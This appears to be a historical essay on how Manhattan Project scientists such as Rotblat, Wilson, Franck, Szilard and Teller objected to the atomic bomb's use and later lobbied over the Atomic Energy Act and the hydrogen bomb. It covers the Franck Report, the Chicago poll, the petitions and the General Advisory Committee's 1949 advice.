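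The dates in Rotblat's account are also a problem. He told Sherwin that Chadwick gave him the news about Germany in October 1944, which surprised Sherwin because the main Alsos discovery came later. Rotblat was certain of the month, and said that Chadwick saw intelligence reports before others did. But he also remembered reaching Los Alamos in January 1944, whereas Norris found him listed in Groves's Washington appointment book on 25 February. Another doubt concerns a box of documents that Rotblat said vanished on a train as he was leaving. Many of his Los Alamos papers are now in an archive in Cambridge, and *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds them inconsistent with some aspects of his account.

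Groves's remark at dinner is plausible, since he testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge of the project. How much it influenced Rotblat's decision to leave is less clear. Rotblat stayed for about eight months after hearing it, and he later told a writer for The New York Review of Books by e-mail that the remark had shocked him but that the news about Germany made him leave. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) puts the dinner after the intelligence finding, which contradicts Rotblat's own order of events.

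Rotblat may still have left on principle, as he said, even if Chadwick had practical reasons to let him go. The official explanation can't settle the matter, because the head of intelligence had forbidden Rotblat to give his real reason. He and Chadwick agreed on a personal reason instead, which was partly true.

### Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, the American physicist whose group Rotblat had worked in, reacted differently to the same doubts. He had been a pacifist before the war. When he joined, he asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, why the Russians were not involved, because he thought leaving them out would probably cause terrible problems later. Oppenheimer changed the subject, as he usually did when Wilson raised such questions.

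In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, recorded in 1982, Wilson said he next put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb), some time between January and April 1945. Oppenheimer warned him that army intelligence would make trouble for him and suggested calling off the meeting. Wilson replied that it was none of the army's business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people gathered in the cold building that housed the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

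Oppenheimer came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to organise the United Nations, and asked whether they should do so without knowing that atomic bombs were possible. The group thought not, reasoning that if the Americans could build a bomb, anyone could, and that a peace settlement that ignored this would be a bad one. Wilson's colleagues distrusted the military and expected it to keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. So they agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it, if only to allow a true peace.

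This was a clever argument for that audience because it gave people who were worried about the bomb a reason to finish it. Their fear of official secrecy was also well founded, since Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to consider sharing the technology openly and both had rejected the idea. Wilson said in 1982 that the meeting "came to the rationalization", though he may have meant only that the participants found a rationale.

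*We're Still Living With the Decisions Made During the Trinity Tests* (Ross, 2025), a critical account of Oppenheimer, describes the meeting differently. In Ross's version, Oppenheimer insisted that better-qualified people would deal with the politics in San Francisco and implied that scientists should keep out of it. In Wilson's 1982 account, Oppenheimer discussed the politics at length and used them to justify finishing the bomb.

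Wilson came to regret staying. Word and Silence's *week of the bomb wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations, includes his remark that he had thought they were fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". He would have liked to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and wrote, "I cannot understand why I did not make that act." His closest explanation was that leaving "simply was not in the air".

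### Why Chicago debated more than Los Alamos

Deadline pressure was part of the atmosphere at Los Alamos. The laboratory was racing to assemble the bombs, and its scientists still had hard problems to solve. The worst was implosion, in which explosives had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from every side. According to Byers, the physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined. This differs from moral disengagement as Bandura describes it, because the question never came up for Feynman and so he did not need to excuse anything.

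Los Alamos was fairly open about physics because Oppenheimer had won an argument with Groves over whether the scientists could talk to one another, as one Nuclear Museum interviewee recalled. Wilson and Rotblat both knew a good deal about the project as a whole. But secrecy left them and their colleagues without reliable news about Germany, which mattered more to the decision to stay, and without permission to tell each other about their doubts. Rotblat remembered evenings when twenty or more people debated world politics, including whether to divide Germany after the war. They generally avoided discussing the bomb, so a physicist who was thinking of leaving could easily have believed that nobody else was.

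Dividing up the work made it easier to leave the larger question to somebody else. Rotblat's task was to measure the gamma rays that uranium gives off when it splits, a respectable physics problem in any setting. Scientists could also assume that Oppenheimer was handling the politics. The physicist Rudolf Peierls knew that Oppenheimer was advising senior officials and relied on him "to put the reasonable ideas across", though he admitted in the passage Ross quotes that this might have been optimistic. Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility. Relying on Oppenheimer made some sense because he had access that Peierls lacked, but it worked only if he shared Peierls's views and passed them on.

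The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago was on a different schedule. Its scientists had designed the reactors that produced plutonium, and by 1944 they had solved their main problems and had time to think about what nuclear energy would do after the war. They discussed international control, demonstrating the bomb's power in an uninhabited place, and even not testing it at all. Younger scientists held seminars although the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. One of them, John Simpson, later recalled not knowing that senior colleagues such as Leo Szilard and James Franck were already discussing the same questions. The two groups eventually joined forces, and their work led to the Franck Report and the Szilard petition.

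Spare time is probably only part of the explanation. Franck had taken part in Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, and von Hippel thinks this experience and Bohr's influence had made him alert to scientists' responsibilities. Arthur Compton, the Met Lab's director, did not share Franck's politics but allowed him to organise a study of the bomb's consequences, whereas Oppenheimer had tried to talk Wilson out of holding a single meeting. The Chicago scientists had also finished most of their work on the bomb, so they could question its use without having to stop building it, which was harder for people at Los Alamos.

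Wilson travelled from Los Alamos to Chicago about once a month to exchange technical information, and he passed on what people at each laboratory were saying about a demonstration. He thought his own support for a demonstration might have come from these visits. So some at Los Alamos had heard the Chicago arguments and carried on anyway, which makes isolation a weaker explanation than the deadline.

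### Testing the reasons for staying

The three tests of a reason are what evidence would end the work, what people who hold the reason do when the facts change, and whether they would accept the same reason from a rival. The table applies these tests to the motives that Rotblat and Wilson describe. The results apply only to the reasons, and many people will have had more than one.

| Reason | What would have ended the work | What happened when the facts changed | Acceptable from a rival? |
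|---|---|---|---|
| Germany might get the bomb first | Proof that Germany had no bomb project | Rotblat left, and nearly everyone else stayed | Yes, if the rival faced an enemy as dangerous as Hitler |
| Scientific curiosity | A successful test, by which time the bomb would exist | Germany's defeat made no difference | No, since a German physicist could be just as curious |
| The bomb would save American lives | Good evidence that Japan would soon surrender anyway | The scientists had little access to such evidence | Doubtful, since any country at war could use it |
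| The United Nations should know about the bomb | The delegates finishing before the bomb was ready | They finished, and the work went on | Doubtful, since few Americans would have welcomed a Soviet demonstration |
| Leaving would harm one's career | Nothing about the bomb itself | Germany's defeat made no difference | No |
| Other people should decide how to use it | Nothing, unless those people stopped the project | Germany's defeat made no difference | No, since Hitler's scientists could have used it too |

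The German threat was the best of these reasons, and Rotblat's version of it passes all three tests. It also came with the simplest condition for leaving. Any colleague of his who had named Germany as the main reason for joining and was still at Los Alamos in June 1945 must have had another reason for staying by then, or had stopped asking whether to stay.

Saving lives is the hardest reason to judge. It was a serious one, since the Americans were planning to invade Japan in November 1945 and expected huge losses. It may also have been why some people joined the project, because the United States had been at war with Japan since 1941. But it did not replace the German threat for scientists like Wilson, who had not joined to fight Japan, and it was common knowledge on the project that Japan lacked the resources to build its own bomb. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan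 would probably have surrendered before the invasion even without the atomic bombs. Historians still dispute that conclusion, and it came too late to inform the scientists' decisions. Scientists who planned to object only after the war would be too late to affect how it ended.

The United Nations argument failed because the delegates agreed the Charter without knowing about the bomb, which was what Wilson's group had wanted to prevent. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945, and the delegates signed the Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the Trinity test. A defender could reply that the Charter did not take effect until October and that the new organisation would still need to know about the bomb. But the test was secret, so the delegates learned nothing from it, and the argument gave no reason to attack a city without warning. The scientists seem to have sincerely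 believed the argument when they adopted it and never rechecked it.

Curiosity and concern for a career explain why people stayed, but they aren't arguments that staying was right. A physicist who admitted she was afraid for her job was not rationalizing, and may have been more honest than a colleague with a better argument. Curiosity also leads people to postpone the moral question until the answer matters less. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Day after Trinity* that after the bombing he first felt fulfilment at having done the job, and only then shock at what they had done.

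Rotblat doesn't fully pass the second test either. He suspected for most of 1944 that Germany could not build a bomb, but he kept working until Chadwick confirmed it. After he returned to Liverpool, he went on teaching nuclear physics for several years to people he knew would work on the British bomb, according to Brown. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave any differently if a similar situation arose.

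## What happened to the scientists' wartime objections?

Most of the scientists who objected during the war wanted the government to use the bomb differently, or to tell other countries about it first. Almost none wanted to stop building it. Rotblat did leave the project, but without protesting, so nobody in authority had to answer him.

Leo Szilard once proposed that scientists agree not to help turn nuclear chain reactions into weapons, as Frederick Lindemann later recalled. Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, had employed Szilard at Oxford before the war. He corresponded with Groves about Szilard in July 1945, when Groves was looking for proof that Szilard had been careless with secrets (Groves and Lindemann, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). Fear of Germany had by then led Szilard to help start the American project, and by 1945 he was asking only for limits on what the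 government did with the result.

### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned on a visit to Los Alamos how far the Americans had got with the atomic bomb. He soon began warning colleagues about an arms race. In the summer of 1944, according to von Hippel, admirers arranged for him to meet Churchill and Roosevelt.

In a memo for Roosevelt, Bohr argued that only a universal agreement could prevent a nuclear arms race. Countries would have to share information about their industry and even their military preparations, and they would do so only if all were guaranteed common security in return. He suggested that scientists who already knew colleagues in other countries could make the first unofficial contacts.

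Roosevelt was interested in talking to Stalin about the bomb, but Churchill vetoed the idea and Roosevelt went along with him. Churchill was afraid that Bohr would leak secrets to the Soviets and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined". Stalin already knew about the British and American bomb programme, and had used intelligence about it to start his own in 1943.

Bohr put his proposal directly to the people who could act on it, but it failed because Churchill disagreed with it and distrusted him. In the spring of 1945, Szilard obtained another letter of introduction to Roosevelt from Einstein, but Roosevelt died on 12 April, before Szilard could meet him. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was not persuaded.

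### The Franck Report

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its official task, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, mostly concerned publicity, research, controls and legislation, much of it for after the war. But the committee also discussed how to use the bomb, and on 1 June, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), it concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The target was to be a military installation or war plant surrounded by homes, in the wording JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reproduces.

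Arthur Compton briefed his staff at the Met Lab on the Interim Committee's findings on 2 June. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how the briefing set off a flurry of activity, and a committee under James Franck finished its report nine days later. The other six members were Szilard, Glenn Seaborg, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the text. Franck's committee was arguing against a recommendation that the Interim Committee had already made.

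Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that America's lead could not last. Scientists in other countries knew the basic facts, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. The Soviet Union almost certainly had its own uranium. A bigger stockpile would not make American cities safe either, because a country that expected to be outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, they expected a serious arms race to begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up, which was about right for the Soviet Union.

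The committee thought only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement, so it mattered a great deal how the world first learned about the bomb. A country that had built such a weapon in secret and suddenly used it would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

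That was their advice if international control looked possible. If it looked hopeless, they thought the government should probably put off even a demonstration. They reasoned that other countries would then join the race later and more reluctantly, and the United States could use the extra time to build a large stockpile. This recommendation suggests that they did not oppose the bomb itself.

The Franck Report is mainly about American security, but it also includes a moral comparison with poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas and did not use them, and polls showed that the public would disapprove of using it even to shorten the war. The committee also wrote that it feared other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", but Manhattan Project censors crossed out that sentence before the report's publication in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored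 Franck Report*, deciphered it from an original copy, though he is not quite certain of "nascent".

Compton, who directed the scientists who wrote the report, forwarded it to Stimson with a covering letter that raised his own objections to it. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein describes two of them: a failed demonstration would prolong the war and cost lives, and without a "military demonstration" the world might never accept the sacrifices that lasting security required. Compton used "military demonstration" to mean dropping the bomb on a city.

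### The Scientific Panel's answer

Stimson wanted the four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel to give their opinion on a demonstration. They were Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. Compton had already argued against a demonstration.

In their reply of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their scientific colleagues disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken America's position in later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. They also thought it would improve international prospects, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel sided with the second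 group and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

The panel members also wrote that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised, although they had just given an opinion on all three.

Von Hippel objects that the question put to the panel was too narrow, because it covered only whether a demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender as effectively as bombing would, and not what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack. This criticism is fair, but the panel's answer went beyond the question. Its first recommendation was to tell Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the weapon before using it and to ask how they could all cooperate. But the panel did not rebut the Franck committee's argument about an arms race, and the government ignored most of the advice about consulting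 allies. On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference in Germany, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

Wellerstein doubts that four physicists were the right people to ask. They were not experts on Japanese politics and had not seen the intercepted messages that showed what Japan's leaders were thinking. They may not have been unanimous either. According to a record the physicist Karl Darrow made on 9 August, his friend Lawrence said that he had favoured a demonstration and that the panel had debated it for about an hour. Lawrence replied that the discussion had taken perhaps ten minutes. He remembered Oppenheimer arguing hardest that a demonstration would convince nobody unless it destroyed a city. By then Japan had agreed to surrender and the bombing looked like a success, so Lawrence had a reason to play down any doubts. Wellerstein does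 not entirely believe him.

The Interim Committee reconsidered the question on 21 June and reaffirmed its position, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. One member, Navy Under-Secretary Ralph Bard, objected to using the bomb without warning. According to a 1958 account by Alice Kimball Smith, quoted in Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Bard resigned on 1 July, obtained an interview with Truman and argued that the naval blockade had made an invasion of Japan unnecessary. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the invasion carefully.

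### The Chicago poll

In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, a director at the Met Lab, to find out what its scientists thought. Daniels took extracts from Compton's letter to eight section chiefs, who showed the questions to members of their groups. Each person put the number of the option closest to their view in an envelope. About two-thirds of the eligible staff voted. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. The vote was most likely on Thursday 12 July, since JF Ptak Science Books puts it before the Trinity test on the 16th.

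| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the most effective military way to bring about a prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
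| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have used these figures to support very different conclusions. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, combined the first two options and told Groves that the scientists generally supported the existing plans. In his memoirs he put that support at 61 percent. In 1960, U.S. News & World Report combined the second and third options and reported that 72 percent had wanted a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. The first three options together give 87 percent who would accept full use in the end. Mitchell (2025) writes in *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings* that over 80 percent favoured only a demonstration, but only 11 percent chose that option.

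How much support the poll shows for the government's plan depends on what voters understood by "a military demonstration in Japan". It could mean destroying a naval base, exploding the bomb high over Tokyo Bay, or bombing a city. Compton had used the phrase for an attack on a city when he forwarded the Franck Report, and the poll's options came from his letter. But voters had not necessarily seen his earlier letter, and the contrast with "full use" suggests something smaller. If Hiroshima counts as the demonstration, the most popular option roughly describes what happened, except that Japan had only three days to respond before the second bomb. If it doesn't, only 15 percent clearly supported the government's plan. The second reading seems more natural, but the results don't show which one voters had in mind.

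None of the options was to stop work. Even the three people who chose the fifth voted to keep developing the weapon in secret.

### The Szilard and Oak Ridge petitions

Szilard wanted the scientists to object on moral grounds, which the Franck committee had mostly left aside. On 3 July he finished a first version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). In it he called atomic bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed it, but Szilard never submitted it because he decided to rewrite it to attract more support.

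He also sent copies to colleagues at Los Alamos and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. In the *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but thought it important for scientists to go on record. He pointed out that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not risking their lives to protest against the Nazis, and that the scientists would risk only the displeasure of the people running the project.

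The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, and is much milder. Szilard now conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight the war. He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to weigh the moral responsibilities even then. Seventy people signed, including Szilard, the physicist Eugene Wigner, an assistant director of the laboratory and several junior chemists and research assistants. Only two of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report signed the petition, Szilard and Nickson.

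At Los Alamos, Szilard relied on Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian physicist, to collect signatures. Teller refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He wrote that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He would stop working rather than protest if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but he was not convinced. He thought that outlawing one weapon was impossible, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to show the public that another war would be fatal. He also did not think that having helped invent the bomb gave scientists the right to decide how to use it.

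Ross recounts that Teller later told a different story. Teller said he had agreed with the petition completely, but that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it on the grounds that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Ross thinks this was probably self-serving, since the two men had since fallen out. Gest notes that the historian Martin Sherwin also found evidence that Teller had never disagreed with Oppenheimer. In his 1945 letter, Teller gave the reasons as his own and did not mention Oppenheimer. Still, Oppenheimer probably did discourage him. Gest looked into the claim that Oppenheimer banned the petition at Los Alamos and concluded that he had only dissuaded Teller.

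Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where scientists at the Clinton Laboratories wrote their own version. They asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon, and to give the Japanese time to consider the consequences of fighting on, before using it without restriction. One signer, Gest, was a young scientist whose group had prepared large amounts of radioactive barium for Los Alamos to use in testing how the bomb would detonate. One popular history reports that 88 people signed at Oak Ridge before the army stopped the petition and a colonel shouted at Wigner for breaching security. But Gest found 67 Oak Ridge signatures in the archives, and about 150 across the different versions.

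Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but his colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. On 19 July he gave it to Compton, asking that nobody open it except the person authorised to open the president's mail. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July along with the other petitions and his own reading of the Chicago poll. Nichols recommended forwarding everything to the president "with the proper comments", partly because this would help keep scientists with political ideas within proper channels. Groves's office delivered the papers to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put them in a secret file.

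In May 1946, Captain Gordon Arneson of the War Department recorded why the petition had stopped there. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had had enough opportunity to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and that the president was out of the country. The first and third reasons were true, but the third was weak because officials were in contact with the president's party by telegram. The second is the most revealing, because the panel had reported that scientists disagreed, but had done so a month before the final petition and had taken the opposite side from the petitioners. Arneson also described the petition as urging the government not to use the bomb in the war at all, although Szilard had deliberately dropped that demand.

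The US government came close to meeting Szilard's main condition anyway. On 26 July, the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, which Japan did not accept. But the terms did not mention the atomic bomb or promise that Japan could keep its emperor.

### How Stimson spared Kyoto

While these objections were failing, Stimson changed the target list. A committee of officers and scientists had been choosing cities since April. Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it met in Oppenheimer's office on 10 and 11 May and put Kyoto first. The city had more than a million people and several war factories, and the committee thought its educated residents would be better able to appreciate the weapon's significance.

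On 30 May, Stimson told Groves that he did not want Kyoto bombed. Groves later remembered him saying that on this matter he was "the kingpin" and that nobody would overrule him. Two days later, Stimson told the commander of the Army Air Forces not to bomb the city without his permission. Groves kept trying to change Stimson's mind. On 21 July, Harrison cabled Stimson at Potsdam that his military advisers "definitely favor your pet city" and wanted to be free to choose Kyoto.

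Stimson wrote in his diary on 24 July (*Stimson diary*, 1945) that he had warned Truman that bombing Kyoto would cause lasting bitterness and might lead Japan to side with the Russians rather than the Americans after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. The bombing order went out the next day with four possible targets: Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki. Nagasaki was added at the last minute because Kyoto had been spared.

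Historians disagree about why Stimson spared Kyoto. He wrote after the war that the city was a shrine of Japanese art and culture, but *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (Writers in Kyoto, 2025) questions whether this is the full explanation. Many websites attribute the decision to fond memories of a visit, perhaps a honeymoon, an account Wellerstein finds a little glib.

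The argument in Stimson's diary resembles the Franck committee's. Both concerned how an attack would affect relations after the war, with the Soviet Union in mind. But Stimson ran the department that would carry out the bombing and could raise the matter with Truman in person. He also asked for much less. Replacing one city with another did not delay the attack or require anyone to rethink it, whereas a demonstration would have done both.

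Even Stimson's influence had limits. In the same conversation with Truman, he brought up the emperor because he thought a promise to preserve the dynasty might decide whether Japan accepted the terms. Byrnes and Truman had already left that promise out of the declaration, and Truman agreed only to keep the point in mind.

Wellerstein argues that the discussion of Kyoto misled Truman, who seems to have thought that he had rejected a civilian target in favour of a military one, although most of the people in every city on the list were civilians. The day after the discussion, Truman wrote in his diary that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". The evidence is mainly what Truman wrote and said at the time, but this reading also fits his later behaviour. After Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to the atomic bombing and told a cabinet colleague that he did not like the idea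 of killing "all those kids".

### Could scientific advice have changed the decision?

Gest quotes the historian Barton Bernstein, who thinks that by 1945 the project had too much momentum, and officials' assumptions were too strong, for a petition to stop it. Gest, who signed one of the petitions, agrees but regrets that Truman never saw it. Wellerstein reaches a similar conclusion about a demonstration of the bomb. It would have required officials to decide whether the bomb was an ordinary weapon or something entirely new, and they were not ready to. He also doubts that a demonstration would have made Japan surrender, since historians dispute whether even the destruction of two cities did.

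Gar Alperovitz argues that American leaders used the bomb to gain the upper hand over the Soviet Union, not to end the war with Japan. If he is right, the Franck committee's warning that the bomb would alarm the Soviets was unlikely to sway those leaders, because that was part of their aim. Other historians reject this account of the leaders' motives.

Ross is more hopeful about what dissent could have done, and blames Oppenheimer for suppressing it. This criticism has some merit. Oppenheimer told Teller, by Teller's account, that scientists should stay out of politics, while he himself was advising the government to use the bomb. A divided Scientific Panel would also have made it harder for Arneson to claim that the scientists had already had their say. But it might not have changed Truman's mind. Bohr had argued his case to Roosevelt and Churchill without success, as had Bard to Truman,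 if Smith's account is right.

It is unclear whether Truman considered a demonstration. Wellerstein writes that nobody told Truman about the option. Clark Clifford, a later adviser, recalled Truman saying that he had thought about it and decided it would not be enough after such a terrible war. Clifford published this in 1991, and Truman's own later accounts of the decision are unreliable, so the lack of any record from 1945 is stronger evidence.

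The government could have used one bomb on a demonstration and delayed the attacks by a week or so, because a third bomb would have been ready by about 18 August and the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November. Malloy's *Four Days in May* describes the order of 25 July as the closest thing to a presidential directive to use the bomb. That order left Washington six days after Szilard handed over his petition, so Truman would have had very little time to reconsider even if the petition had reached him promptly.

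The Scientific Panel's meeting in June was a better opportunity, because officials had asked for scientists' advice. But the objectors still had little to bargain with. The Met Lab's scientists had little work on the bomb left to withhold, and they were not threatening to withhold it. Scientists at Los Alamos were still doing work the government needed, but Szilard's petition never circulated there.

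## Did atomic scientists have more influence after the war?

After Hiroshima, scientists no longer had to send their objections through General Groves. The public now knew that the bomb existed, so scientists could talk to newspapers and members of Congress about who should control it. Within a year they had helped to defeat a bill that the army wanted. But in 1949, the government's most senior scientific advisers tried and failed to stop the hydrogen bomb.

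### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Two lawyers drafted an atomic energy bill for the War Department and Stimson's Interim Committee. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, with Truman's support. Under the bill, part-time commissioners would oversee a powerful administrator and deputy, and military officers could hold both posts. Many scientists had put up with military control of research during the war but did not want it in peacetime. They also objected to the penalties for breaking security rules, which were ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine according to Atomic Archive.

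May allowed one day of hearings and heard mainly from supporters of the bill, including Groves. Szilard, the chemist Harold Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May gave way and added a second day, when Szilard presented a petition from scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge. They argued that the new commission could use its security rules to hide what it was doing and escape criticism.

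Younger scientists did most of the lobbying. According to von Hippel, they formed an association at each of the main Manhattan Project sites and sent representatives to Washington, who within a month opened a small office and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists (FAS). They went around Capitol Hill explaining nuclear physics to congressmen. Newsweek called them the "reluctant lobby", according to FAS's *President's Message*, and many did feel that science should stay out of politics. But Time's *The Guilty Men* reported in 1945 that some had talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown.

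Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly. All three had sat on the wartime Scientific Panel, which Arneson later cited as proof that scientists had already been heard. Nobody could cite their letter as proof of the same thing, because their younger colleagues were in Washington contradicting it.

The scientists also had powerful allies. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, held up the bill with a procedural manoeuvre. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, all supported civilian control. John Snyder, an official close to Truman, sent him a critical analysis of the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon, a Democrat, became chairman of a special committee on atomic energy and appointed Condon as its adviser. He introduced a rival bill on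 20 December.

It is hard to say how much of this the scientists caused. Truman had his own reason to drop the May-Johnson bill, which would have limited his power to remove commissioners. But Congress had been about to pass it after one day of hearings, and the scientists' protests gave the bill's other opponents time to organise.

### What the scientists won and lost

The first version of McMahon's bill was close to what the scientists wanted. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told McMahon's committee that a British physicist had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Senators toughened the bill and renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information". Vandenberg, who had helped to block the army's bill, won an amendment that gave the armed forces a formal role. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

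The U.S. Congress' final law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of bomb production and nuclear research. A Military Liaison Committee could object to their actions on military uses of atomic energy, and if the secretary of war or the navy agreed, he could take the objection to the president. A serving officer had to run the weapons division.

The secrecy rules were harsher than the ones the scientists had protested. All information about making atomic weapons or producing their fuel became "restricted data" unless the commission decided publishing it was safe. Anyone who passed on such data intending to harm the United States could face life imprisonment or death. The FBI also had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of new staff.

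*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry that Wellerstein started in The President and the Bomb, says the scientists' movement helped defeat the army's May-Johnson bill, but that last-minute changes thwarted some of the movement's goals. Its main example is the heavy punishments. This assessment is more convincing than the National WWII Museum's conclusion that the scientists succeeded in their broader mission and that restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. The victory on civilian control was narrower than the campaign made it sound, because the May-Johnson bill had also provided for a commission with civilian members.

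Domestic control was also only part of what the scientists wanted. They wanted international control too, but the United Nations never agreed on it. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), the main history of the movement, covers their warnings that America could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence existed and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. Smith knew many of the people involved, had lived at Los Alamos and had worked as assistant editor of the movement's magazine, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so she was not a detached observer.

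The movement faded once the Act passed. Public interest fell, and most of the scientists went back to research and teaching. In March 1948 a congressional committee called Condon one of the weakest links in atomic security. This began a long campaign against him, which *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) describes as relentless. Meanwhile, the commission went on building bombs, which the Act allowed as long as the president consented at least once a year.

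### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Under the Act, the president also appointed nine civilians to advise the commission on scientific and technical questions. They chose Oppenheimer as their chairman. Their hardest question was whether to support a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, which Teller, Lawrence and others called for after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

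An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. In the Super, an atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its atoms fused and released far more energy. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make the explosion bigger, so the only limit on the bomb's power was what a plane or ship could carry.

Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. In their report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. None of the eight would endorse making it a high priority. The same report recommended studying how to produce more bomb fuel and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should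 give up the Super, so they attached two statements.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others | Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi |
| Main objection | The danger to mankind outweighs any military advantage, and the bomb could become "a weapon of genocide" | Starting the programme is wrong on ethical principle, because the bomb is "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" |
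| What the United States should do | Never build it, and so set an example of limits on war | Say publicly that building it would be wrong, and invite other countries to pledge not to |
| What if the Soviet Union builds one? | American atomic bombs would be a comparable reply, and an American Super would not deter the Soviets from trying | Atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate, and the United States could probably detect a Soviet test |

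The minority, Fermi and Rabi, used stronger moral language than the majority, but they would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response, while the majority wanted to give up the weapon unconditionally. Fermi explained his view in 1954 testimony, reprinted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002): "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born". If that failed, he thought the United States should go ahead, with regret.

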